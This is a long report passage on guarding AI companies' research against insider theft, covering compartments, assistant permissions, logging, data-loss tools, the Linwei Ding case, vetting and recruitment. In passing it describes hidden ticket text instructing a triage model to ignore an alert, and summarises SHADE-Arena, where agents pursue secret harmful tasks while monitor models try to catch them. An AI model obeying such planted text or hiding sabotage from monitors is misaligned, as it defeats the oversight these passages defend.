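OpenAI calls its compartments "tents". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the company used them for o1, a model it developed in 2024, and kept code, data and conversations separate between teams. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that only staff cleared for the project, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it in shared office space. This rule reduces the risk of people overhearing conversations, which file permissions can't prevent.

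Some staff found the early version almost impossible to work with. One person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said that OpenAI later gave more people access to the parts they needed without giving them the rest. This probably helped security as well as the work, because when access is all or nothing, an engineer who needs one component has to be given the whole project, and more people end up knowing all of it.

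The Decoder reports that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* the changes were part of a wider investment in security and not a response to a particular incident. These accounts all derive from one *Financial Times* article based on unnamed sources. They are good evidence that OpenAI used tents and that staff complained, but they do not show how much work slowed down or whether the tents stopped a theft.

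By November 2026 OpenAI had also divided its offices, with "tented spaces", turnstiles, and different access rules for private and public meeting rooms, according to Constantin. Meta has gone further with its Superintelligence Lab, which has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. A closed building protects whiteboards, screens and lunchtime conversation, which software can't do, but it doesn't protect a design document in a chat channel that the rest of the company can read.

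Digital boundaries often fail because of how companies store code. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains why a shared repository like OpenAI's is hard to divide. OpenAI uses GitHub, where read permission applies to a whole repository. A company can require approval before anyone changes a particular folder, but it can't hide that folder from people who can read the rest. A research team that needs a real compartment must therefore have its own repository, even though engineers find a shared one more convenient.

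### AI assistants that search across boundaries

An internal AI assistant can leak information across even carefully designed compartments. Engineers make it useful by connecting it to the company's documents, code and messages, and the easy way to do this is to give it one account that can read everything. When an employee asks a question, the assistant searches with its own permissions, so its answer can include the contents of a document the employee is not allowed to read. Neither the employee nor the assistant has broken into anything, and the document's log may record only that the assistant opened it.

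The assistant should instead search with the permissions of the person asking. The system has to check them before it retrieves anything, because a model that has read a restricted document may reveal part of it even when instructed not to. Titles need the same check, since a search result called "ALPINE: results with synthetic data" reveals information before anyone opens it. The system can also leak secrets by saving an answer written for an ALPINE researcher and reusing it for someone without access to ALPINE.

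OpenAI appears to follow this principle in at least one tool. In *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe an assistant for analysing company data that they built around OpenAI's own permissions. ITDigest reports that users can reach only information they are already allowed to see. This is important because the tool has many potential users. A manager on the project told VentureBeat that more than 4,000 of OpenAI's 5,000 employees used her team's data tools.

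Even when permissions are set correctly, an AI assistant adds risk because it lets users search much faster through what they may already read. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. AsiaOne reports that, according to the court filing, he also used it to find out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The reported allegation does not include a claim that the tool bypassed his permissions, and it wouldn't have needed to if staff calendars and travel plans were open to every engineer. Companies should therefore shorten their access lists before they connect an assistant, because it can expose secrets that were protected only by being hard to find.

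Agents that work unattended need more care. Erik Avakian, a security adviser quoted by Plumb, recommends first listing everything an agent can open with its credential (the key or token that gives it access). He would give each agent its own identity, the narrowest permissions possible and credentials that soon expire. This fits with following the user's permissions if the company also ensures that an agent can never open more than the person who started it can. The separate identity then lets an investigator tell the agent's actions from the person's.

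A user who belongs to several compartments creates another problem, because the assistant could combine material from all of them in one answer. Larkfield could require such users to choose one compartment at the start of each session. Models trained on restricted material are harder to control, because no permission check can remove what a model has learned. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want a review before anyone trains a model on sensitive insights, and they want the resulting model to stay inside the same boundary as the documents. At ISL4, they also forbid coding assistants that send material to an outside vendor.

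### What secrecy costs research

RAND's specialists disagreed sharply about measures that would damage productivity, collaboration or company culture. Most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive, but they differed over whether a given company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thinks company leaders have already decided. He wrote that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne.

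The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of research under compartments. General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the US Army, wanted each person to know only what their job required. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he argued that this helped the work as well as security, because it kept scientists working on their own problems. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped to start the project, disagreed. He told a congressional committee in 1945 that compartments had delayed the project by about 18 months. He said it was slow to realise that it could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb because different people knew the two relevant facts and could not put them together. Szilard disliked Groves and his figure cannot be tested, so it is only an informed opinion.

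Groves made an exception at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded him that the scientists had to discuss one another's work, and they did so at a regular colloquium. Los Alamos became one large compartment for people with scientific clearance. This openness helped them solve a very hard problem in a little over two years, but it also meant a spy among them could learn a great deal.

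At least two were spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British delegation, and Groves's staff relied on British assurances about him. He had worked on separating uranium in New York before moving to Los Alamos, so he could report on two parts of the project that Groves had tried to keep apart. Theodore Hall, also a physicist, was 19 when he first approached the Soviets. Both men worked on implosion, the method of detonating a plutonium bomb, and told Moscow about it without knowing about each other. The Soviet Union's first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

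Compartments could not have kept implosion from Fuchs and Hall, because both men needed to understand it to do their jobs. The project had to rely on vetting them, and the vetting failed. Limited access did reduce what David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos who also spied for the Soviets, could give away. He saw parts and overheard talk but didn't have the physicists' access, and his sketches were much cruder than what Fuchs supplied.

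Wartime patents provide better statistical evidence. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. The orders stopped inventors from disclosing their work or applying for patents abroad, and the government lifted nearly all of them in 1945. Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also made the inventions harder to sell and reduced later inventions that built on them. Affected firms moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960.

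These orders hid inventions from every other firm and held up the patents that would have rewarded the inventor. By contrast, researchers outside an AI company's compartment still work for the company that owns the secret, and someone can let them in within a day. So Gross's result supports the general point that people don't build on work they can't see, but Larkfield can't use it to estimate how much a compartment would slow its researchers.

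Larkfield can measure some of that. If outsiders make ten requests a week and each takes four hours of staff time, the compartment uses 40 hours a week, about one full-time job. One salary is a small expense to protect a method worth $300 million to a thief. The company should also record how long people wait and how often two teams find that they have done the same experiment. It can't count the ideas lost because the right two people never talked. For that reason, it should reserve strict compartments for a few secrets with long useful lives and let the rest of its research circulate under the looser rules of ISL2.

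### Giving safety staff access

AI companies employ people to look for dangers in their own models, and compartments can keep these people from seeing what they need. Compartments nearly led to an accident in the Manhattan Project. In his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing enriched material in quantities that could have started a chain reaction. Because of the secrecy, they did not know enough about the material to recognise the danger. After a visiting physicist noticed it, Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the relevant physics to the plant's staff. He told Feynman to insist that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew this physics.

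*OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over their handling of confidential information. OpenAI told CBS News that the three had broken its policies and gone outside established procedures (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The case raised questions about oversight, and it shows why staff need to know in advance whom they may tell about a risk. Otherwise, those who find one may keep quiet for fear of dismissal, or take it to someone who has no right to the material. The case isn't evidence that a compartment prevented a safety review.

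The best way to address this worry is for every compartment's access list to name at least one safety reviewer, chosen by someone other than the compartment's owner. Reviewers should see the original experiments as well as any summary, because a research team may leave out a danger that it hasn't noticed or doesn't want to discuss. They must also be allowed to report concerns to a named person outside the compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the measures for ISL2, so even a company with informal compartments should give reviewers a way to report concerns.

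Reviewers with broad access pose the same danger as administrators. If ten of them can enter all 50 compartments, the rate used earlier implies about a 1% chance that a spy among them could take everything. Larkfield could assign each reviewer to five compartments and give only two people access to all of them, with stricter vetting for those two. At ISL5, the ban on belonging to several top compartments would rule out even this arrangement. A reviewer there could study one project closely but might miss a danger that arises only when someone combines it with another project. The company would have to decide whether finding such dangers justifies an exception.

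## Monitoring applications, devices and accounts

Compartments limit who can open a secret, but not what those people then do with it. To detect a spy with authorised access, a company has to record activity on its systems, compare it with normal activity, block the riskiest transfers and have someone investigate the rest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add formal insider-threat programmes at ISL3, the level that should stop a lone insider or a criminal team.

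### What to log

Each log entry should show who did what, to which file, when and from which device.

| Event | What to record | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches | Words typed, results opened | Interest in projects outside a person's job |
| Repository reads | Files opened, copies of whole repositories | Bulk collection of code |
| Downloads and uploads | File, size, destination account | Movement to private storage |
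| Chat exports | Channel, dates, number of messages | Collection of informal research notes |
| Printing | Document, number of pages | Copying that creates no outgoing network traffic |
| Badge entries | Door, time, camera footage | Odd hours, or someone using another person's badge |
| AI agents' actions | Agent, person who started it, instruction, files opened | A person collecting through an agent |

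AI agents can make a company's other records unreliable if their activity is logged under the user's name. An engineer who reads 30 files a day will appear to read 3,000 once an agent starts working for her, and a real theft could go unnoticed among them. Giving agents separate identities prevents this. The user's instruction to the agent is often more useful than the list of files the agent read. A request to summarise every team's notes on training schedules is worth asking the user about, even if she had permission to read them all.

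Administrators can delete records of their own activity unless the company immediately copies each entry to a separate system run by other people. That system needs its own compartment, because a collection of everyone's searches and chats would help a spy work out what is worth stealing. Cloud providers and other suppliers also hold logs, and the company's contracts with them should give it access to those logs.

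### Learning what is normal

Behaviour analytics software first measures each user's usual activity for weeks or months. Suppose a Larkfield engineer opens an average of 20 documents a week from other teams, with a standard deviation (the typical variation from week to week) of 5. If she opens 45 one week, five standard deviations above her average, the software compares her with colleagues in the same job. If they are all reading more because a launch is near, her risk score falls. If only her reading has increased, and she also worked at 3 a.m. from a new laptop, the score passes a threshold and the software raises an alert.

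A patient spy can stay under the threshold by changing his behaviour slowly. Someone who collects 5% more each week will double the amount in about 14 weeks, although no week differs much from the one before. Comparing current activity with activity a year earlier helps against this, and comparing new staff with their colleagues helps against someone who has spied since the first day. Neither comparison helps if a spy wants only documents his job requires him to read.

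Honest people also often depart from their baselines. They change teams, return from parental leave, or read widely in the week before a performance review. The software can't distinguish these changes from theft, so companies should use its alerts only to start enquiries.

### Stopping data on its way out

Data loss prevention software checks files as they leave by email, upload, printer or removable drive. It may look for a label such as ALPINE, particular words, or a digital fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents). An exact fingerprint changes completely if someone alters one letter. Better systems fingerprint overlapping passages, so they can recognise a paragraph pasted into a new document. They still miss screenshots unless they also read text in images, and network monitoring cannot detect someone photographing a screen with a phone.

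A blunter rule is to block uploads to any storage account the company doesn't own. This works even when the software can't recognise the contents. Staff will need exceptions, such as for sending a draft paper to a university co-author, and each exception should have an expiry date. If exceptions take a week to arrange, people will start doing ordinary work on their own phones, which the company can't monitor.

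For model weights, a company can also limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. Anthropic described such limits when it introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. A thief could copy it out in about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would cut the 93 days to about 23, but make the model somewhat worse. The limit must allow legitimate traffic, so it suits isolated research servers better than servers used by millions of customers.

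The same limit does not protect algorithmic insights. A one-page description of a training method contains about 3,000 characters, which would pass through the slower connection in a fortieth of a second.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best public record of these tools in use comes from Google, which had extensive logging but still took 19 months to discover that one of its engineers was uploading secrets to a private account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google ran data loss prevention software and logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It combined badge times with the network addresses from which people logged in, and both software and analysts checked the results. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system produced an "Impossible Location Signal". Google also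 limited the relevant files to people whose jobs involved them, including Linwei Ding, who wrote software for its AI data centres.

Ding regularly copied material from confidential documents into Apple Notes, a note-taking program on his work laptop. On 21 May 2022 he began turning these notes into PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. By the time he stopped the following spring, he had transferred 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to government figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. A new PDF made from notes may not carry the original's label or match its fingerprint. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reports that he had taken copious notes since joining the company, so behaviour analytics might have treated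 the copying as normal too. The uploads were unusual, and Google had a record of them, but it did not act on it until December 2023.

By then Ding had been chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and had founded another. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files (66, according to The Wire China) to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some contained information about employees, so Google suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and signed an affidavit saying he had deleted any Google material, and the investigator closed the case.

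It was one in the morning where Ding was. A colleague had scanned Ding's badge at his Google building in California on 4, 6 and 8 December to make him appear to be at work. If the login address is genuine, a false badge entry should make the location check more likely to raise an alarm. The indictment does not record whether the check raised one that week.

On 29 December Google learned from a tip that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Camera footage revealed the badge trick. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* adds that he downloaded the stolen secrets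 to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning on 26 December, which was after the affidavit. If Google had run the same search on 8 December, it would have found the earlier uploads before he made that copy.

The dates also show how long a company needs to keep its logs. Two years of records would have covered the whole theft. With twelve months, Google would have missed everything uploaded before the end of December 2022, including nearly 600 documents from the first three months of the theft. With six months, it would have found none of the uploads from 2022 and early 2023.

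In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). At an earlier hearing Chhabria had doubted that Ding's contacts with Chinese state bodies in autumn 2023 could prove what he intended the previous April. Google's logs could show what Ding copied and when, but not whom he intended to benefit.

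Ding's theft convictions stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of a year minus one day, two years' supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. His lawyers argued that the notes were for his own use and that much of the technology was already public in patents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone.

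Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That makes the case more worrying for defenders, because Ding tipped Google off by using his own name on stage, which a trained intelligence officer would not have done. One case can't show how often monitoring systems fail, because the thefts they stop early rarely reach a court.

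### Why most alerts are false

Google's investigator may have closed the case quickly because most such alerts concern honest people. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom five are spies. Its software flags 90% of the spies in a year and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 spies
- 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50 honest staff
- 4.5 ÷ 54.5 ≈ 8%

The company flags about 54 people, about 8% of whom are spies. If it employs only one spy, the share falls below 2%. If it employs none, it still flags 50 people and can't tell from the alerts that they are all innocent.

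Even these figures depend on very good software. A 1% chance of a false alarm per person per year is one false alarm in every 25,000 days worked. If the rate were 1% per person per day, analysts would receive 50 false alarms every day, or about 12,500 a year. A company buying such software should therefore ask whether a quoted error rate applies to a person, a day or an event.

A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the first signal is unusual reading and the second is an upload to private storage, and the second signal flags 60% of spies and 2% of honest staff.

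| Whom the company flags | Spies | Honest staff | Share who are spies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone with unusual reading | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Anyone with either signal | 4.8 | 149 | 3% |
| Only people with both signals | 2.7 | 1 | 73% |

Requiring both signals eliminates nearly all false alarms but misses almost half the spies. A company can briefly check the logs after the first signal and wait for a second signal before starting a full investigation.

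Real signals are seldom independent. Someone preparing to change teams may read widely and save personal files for the same innocent reason. If 20% of the honest people with unusual reading also upload something, instead of 2%, about ten of them will show both signals, and the share of spies among people with both will drop from 73% to 21%. Signals from different sources, such as a network log and a colleague's report, make better combinations. Contact with a decoy file is an especially useful second signal because honest staff have almost no reason to open one.

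Compartments also reduce the share of flags that are false alarms. In the earlier example, each of the 60 people who know Larkfield's training method had a 1 in 100 chance of being a spy, so the same software would be right about nearly half the people it flagged among them. A company with few analysts should have them watch its most valuable compartments first.

### Sorting the alerts

An analyst first looks for harmless explanations. A work ticket may show that the engineer moved to a new project on Monday, which would account for most of the reading. The analyst then checks how sensitive the files are and which compartments the person can enter. Before closing an alert about an upload, the analyst should search at least two years of that person's transfers to private storage. Google did this for Ding only after the tip. Limiting the search to transfers keeps the analyst from reading the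 person's private messages.

The analyst shouldn't start by questioning the employee, because a spy would learn of the suspicion and could destroy evidence or leave the country. If the alert still looks serious, a second analyst should review it and pass it to the investigators and lawyers who handle suspected espionage. If not, the first analyst records why, because three alerts with different excuses may look worse together than each did alone.

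Checking the logs of 54 people at four hours each takes 216 hours, or between five and six weeks of one analyst's time. Full investigations at 80 hours each would take 4,320 hours, the work of more than two people for a year. They would cost perhaps half a million to a million dollars at the salaries reported for this work.

Losing good staff could do more harm. If the company interrogates all 50 innocent people and one in ten resigns, it loses five researchers a year, some of whom will take what they remember to a competitor. Investigating through logs alone spares most people an interrogation. If the company has to interview someone and finds nothing, it should tell that person so in writing and remove the case from the records managers see.

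False alarms may also fall more heavily on some groups. Google automatically restricted network access for staff travelling to China, North Korea and Iran. Such travel is a reasonable trigger for technical precautions, but treating it as a sign of guilt would mostly flag people visiting family. According to The Wire China, a series of prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin during the first Trump administration mostly failed. Companies should compare false-alarm rates between groups and drop any signal that mainly reflects where an employee's family lives. US law also prohibits employment discrimination based on national origin.

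A language model can take over much of the first check by comparing an alert with the relevant tickets and project plans in seconds. The analyst should be able to see the records behind the model's conclusion, since an insider can write a false explanation in a ticket or hide text there that instructs the model to ignore the alert.

### How well detection performs in tests

Researchers seldom get to test these systems on real staff. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013) is an exception. Ted Senator and colleagues tested PRODIGAL, a system funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, on records from the monitored computers of about 5,500 people at one company. These people generated some 5.5 million actions a day. A separate team added the activity of invented malicious insiders to the records, and the researchers tried to find it using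 more than 100 measures of behaviour.

On two months of data, the best area under the ROC curve was 0.979, meaning the system had about a 98% chance of ranking a randomly chosen malicious day of one user's activity above a randomly chosen ordinary one. The 50 days it ranked as most suspicious contained 65 times as many malicious days as 50 picked at random. Even so, if one day in 1,000 were malicious, the top 50 would contain about three malicious days and 47 false alarms. The test combined real ordinary activity with fictitious insiders, so it can't show how well the system would detect a spy trying to avoid it.

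Most later studies use entirely synthetic data, often from a collection made for Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division. One widely used version has 1,000 imaginary employees, 70 of them malicious. If software caught 90% of the malicious employees and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 87% of the people it flagged would be malicious, compared with 8% in the company with five spies among 5,000 staff. High scores on this collection are therefore much less promising than they seem.

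Jiongchi Yu and colleagues showed that the test data can also be too easy. For *Chimera* (2025), they had language models play employees in a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution, holding meetings, doing routine work and carrying out 15 kinds of insider attack. Existing detection methods had an average F1 score of 0.83 on the resulting logs, compared with 0.99 on the CERT data. The F1 score combines the share of culprits found with the share of alerts that are correct. The *Chimera* logs were also synthetic, so scores on a real company's logs could be even lower.

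Language models can also detect harmful activity, particularly by AI agents. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then asked other models to tell from a record of the agents' actions which were pursuing the harmful task. The best monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an area under the curve of 0.87. Both agents and monitors have improved greatly since then, and the study took place entirely in simulated workplaces. The study supports having a model read agents' logs, but a company running thousands of honest agents would face the same base-rate problem as it does with people.

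### Searching for leakers at OpenAI

*The Information* reported in early 2026 that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to find people who talk to journalists. When an article about the company appears, staff enter its text into the tool, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The tool looks for files and channels that contain the same information and shows who had access to them. The report did not establish that staff had caught anyone with it.

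Much of this is what an investigator would do by hand. If 300 people could read a leaked document, access to it is almost no evidence against any one of them. If a second leaked fact appears in a file open to 200 people, and only 12 people could read both, the investigator has a manageable list. But this reasoning assumes that one person leaked both facts and that nobody overheard either of them. If a journalist had a different source for each fact, the investigator could end up pursuing 12 innocent people.

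The tool would be more dangerous if it also ranked people by their complaints or writing style, because investigators tend to look for evidence that supports the first name they see. The company should limit the tool to returning documents and access lists, and leave any judgement about people to an investigator who must explain it in writing.

Finding leakers is also a poor test of a company's ability to find spies. When information leaks to the press, investigators can see what got out and roughly when. A foreign service keeps what it steals secret, so investigators have no article to work back from. Leak investigations may also frighten employees who would otherwise report a colleague's suspicious behaviour or a dangerous experiment.

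### What US law allows

American employers can monitor their own systems extensively. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, but it makes exceptions for consent and certain business uses. Most AI companies therefore ask staff to accept monitoring when they join. A company that runs its own email service can also generally read what is stored there.

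States add conditions. Since May 2022, New York has required employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and obtain their acknowledgement. Connecticut and Delaware also have notice laws. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anybody records it. Since 2023, its privacy law has also given employees of larger companies the right to know what data their employer collects about them. From January 2027, further California rules will cover companies that let software replace human judgement in decisions such as dismissal. A company that fires someone on an analytics score alone would face legal trouble and, in the example above, a 92% chance of having the wrong person.

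A company mostly can't monitor employees' private accounts. It can log an upload to someone's personal storage, but it can't use a saved password to look inside. The FBI obtained a search warrant for the contents of Ding's two accounts. Federal labour law also protects most staff below management when they discuss pay or working conditions with one another, so searching chat messages for signs of discontent could be illegal even if the company calls it counterintelligence.

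Whistleblower law limits how a company can respond to some of the transfers it detects. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. Data loss prevention software cannot distinguish an engineer sending a file to a lawyer for this purpose from an engineer stealing it.

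California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds whistleblower protection specific to AI. It covers employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that build the most computing-intensive models. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

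Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

SB 53 probably does not protect an engineer who works on making models faster and happens to discover a danger. California's older whistleblower law covers her if she reports a suspected breach of the law, but many dangerous experiments break no law. None of these acts gives employees a general right to pass company secrets to a journalist.

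### Keeping spy-hunting from becoming retaliation

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell an honest investigation from a punishment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher there, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had warned board members about weak protection against foreign spies and received a formal reprimand. OpenAI later fired him, in 2024, over a document he had shared with outside researchers, which he said contained nothing sensitive. The company said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and they have the same difficulty with the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

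Larkfield could make its decisions easier to check by keeping reports of danger away from its counterintelligence staff. An outside law firm would run the reporting channel on its own servers and answer to a committee of the board. Larkfield would not log visits to the channel from company devices, because the time of a visit could identify an anonymous reporter. It would also tell employees which government offices and lawyers they may contact, so that someone in a hurry doesn't send a secret file to the wrong place.

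Before investigators examined a named person's messages, they would submit their evidence to the law firm. A lawyer would check whether that person had made a report. If so, the lawyer would ask when the suspicion began and whether Larkfield had treated similar behaviour by others the same way. The investigators would never learn that a report existed, and no manager criticised in it could take part in the decision. The review might take a day, so in an emergency Larkfield could first suspend the person's access to a particular compartment and then seek review within 24 hours.

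Larkfield should also log the investigators' searches. Every few months an outside reviewer would look at a random sample, including cases the analysts had closed, and tell the board how many people the analysts had examined and how many of those had done nothing wrong. Without this check, an investigator could look up a former partner or a manager's critic, and a spy in the security team could find out whom the company suspected.

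A spy could try to exploit these protections by filing a complaint when an investigation seemed close. The complaint would send the evidence to the law firm without stopping the case, and a record that the uploads began eight months before the complaint would be enough to let the investigators continue.

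## Screening staff and protecting them from recruitment

A company that relies on its logs to catch spies can detect them only after it has given them accounts. It can also act before any spying starts, when a person applies for a job, when a manager asks to add them to a compartment, or when a recruiter first contacts them.

### Checking who an applicant is

A background check proves less than many employers assume. A screening firm searches for convictions, court judgments and past jobs under the name and date of birth that the applicant supplied. An applicant who gives the details of another real person therefore passes if that person has a clean record.

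In July 2024, KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, discovered that a software engineer it had hired was a North Korean using a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. It had interviewed him four times by video and checked his background and references. He began loading malicious software onto his company laptop as soon as it arrived. The security team isolated the machine within about half an hour, and KnowBe4 said he had taken no data.

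In May 2022 the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned that thousands of North Korean IT workers, mostly based in China and Russia, were posing as remote workers from other countries. Some earned more than $300,000 a year, and much of that money went to the North Korean government. The worker applies under a stolen or borrowed identity. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop, connects it at home and installs remote-access software, so that the worker abroad appears to log in from an American address. Christina Chapman ran one of these "laptop farms" from her house in Arizona. She pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Her scheme used 68 stolen identities, reached 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

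Most of these workers want the salary, but they get the same access as any other engineer. The FBI reported in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code to private accounts and demanded money to keep it secret. In a case announced that June, prosecutors alleged that someone using such a scheme had opened export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI equipment. Anthropic's prospectus mentions applicants with false identities without naming a country, and a competitor or another state could use the same method.

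The best defence against remote impostors is to have every new employee collect their laptop in person. A member of staff checks the employee's face against their passport and a still from the video interview, then hands over the laptop and a physical security key. If Larkfield hires 200 remote staff a year and each trip costs $1,500, the rule costs $300,000 a year. Recruiters can also call former employers on numbers they looked up themselves, and question any applicant who wants the laptop sent to an address that isn't on their documents.

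An employee can pass an identity check and then let someone else do the job. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, an American living in Maryland, showed an employer his own passport in a video interview in 2023 and then let a man in China do the work. At least 13 companies hired him, and one assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration. He pleaded guilty in 2025. Managers can catch this by calling remote staff without notice and asking them to explain their recent work. Identity checks also will not catch a planted employee who applies under his own name with a genuine degree.

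### Matching vetting to access

Larkfield can't closely investigate all 3,000 of its staff. At 20 hours each, that would take 60,000 hours, or about 30 people working for a year. Investigating the 60 people who know its best training method would take only 1,200 hours. So it makes sense to confirm everyone's identity, qualifications and past jobs, and to save the longer interview for people joining a sensitive compartment, including administrators.

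The longer interview covers outside jobs, shareholdings, serious debts and anyone who might put pressure on the person. An investigator then checks the answers against company registers and other public records. An annual declaration of outside work would have forced Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, either to disclose his roles at two Chinese start-ups or to lie in writing, and a register search might have exposed the lie. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the *Financial Times* it runs "strict" personnel vetting. Anthropic has good reason not to publish the questions, since applicants could rehearse the answers.

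US law limits how employers can screen applicants. They need an applicant's written consent before ordering a background report from an outside firm, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Federal law also bars most private employers from giving applicants lie detector tests. This is a small loss, since the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests, in 1986 and 1991, while spying for Moscow. A company also can't run its own government clearance investigations, and needs a government sponsor before it can employ the cleared personnel that RAND's scheme includes at ISL5.

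Vetting finds existing problems, such as false qualifications or an undeclared company, but it misses people who are honest when they join and agree to spy years later. Larkfield should therefore repeat the interview every year or two for anyone still in the compartment.

### Teaching staff how recruiters work

Recruiters usually start with a request that an honest person could accept. The law firm Steptoe, summarising a video by FBI official Roman Rozhavsky, describes foreign officers using AI-generated personas and online consulting companies. They may first pay for a research paper or policy analysis, and ask for proprietary information only later. By then the employee has taken money, may have hidden it from their employer, and has something to lose by refusing.

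In 2021 a US jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), who had tried to recruit an engineer at GE Aviation, which makes jet engines. In 2017 Xu's associates invited the engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing and paid his expenses. Xu introduced himself under a false name as the representative of a science association. Over the following months his requests became more specific, until he asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. The FBI was already involved by then, and police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to Belgium to meet the engineer.

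In a useful briefing, staff work through such a sequence and say when they would report it. For example, a consultant might offer a Larkfield engineer $2,000 for a paper on trends in the cost of training models. A month later the consultant asks which cost savings work best in practice, and then what Larkfield does. The engineer should report the first offer, before there is anything to confess. Eric O'Neill, the former FBI operative quoted by Ma, lists other signs, such as a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets. Each also occurs in innocent friendships, so staff should treat them as reasons to ask for advice.

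Recruiters and hackers also impersonate real insiders. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Proofpoint attributed to a China-aligned group. In February 2026 the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July they posed as two former US officials and invited experts to join a fictitious policy panel or help with a Senate report. They sent malicious files and asked for passwords in later messages, after the first contact had made them seem genuine.

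Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all interested in AI policy, and thought the group wanted to learn how the US makes policy, rather than to steal technology. It based the attribution on the malware, the servers and the choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied US hacking allegations. The method would work as well against a company's researchers, who often get requests for comments from people they have never met. Staff should confirm an unexpected request through a contact address they already have, and the company should give outsiders a way to check whether a message came from one of its employees.

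### Reporting contacts and travel

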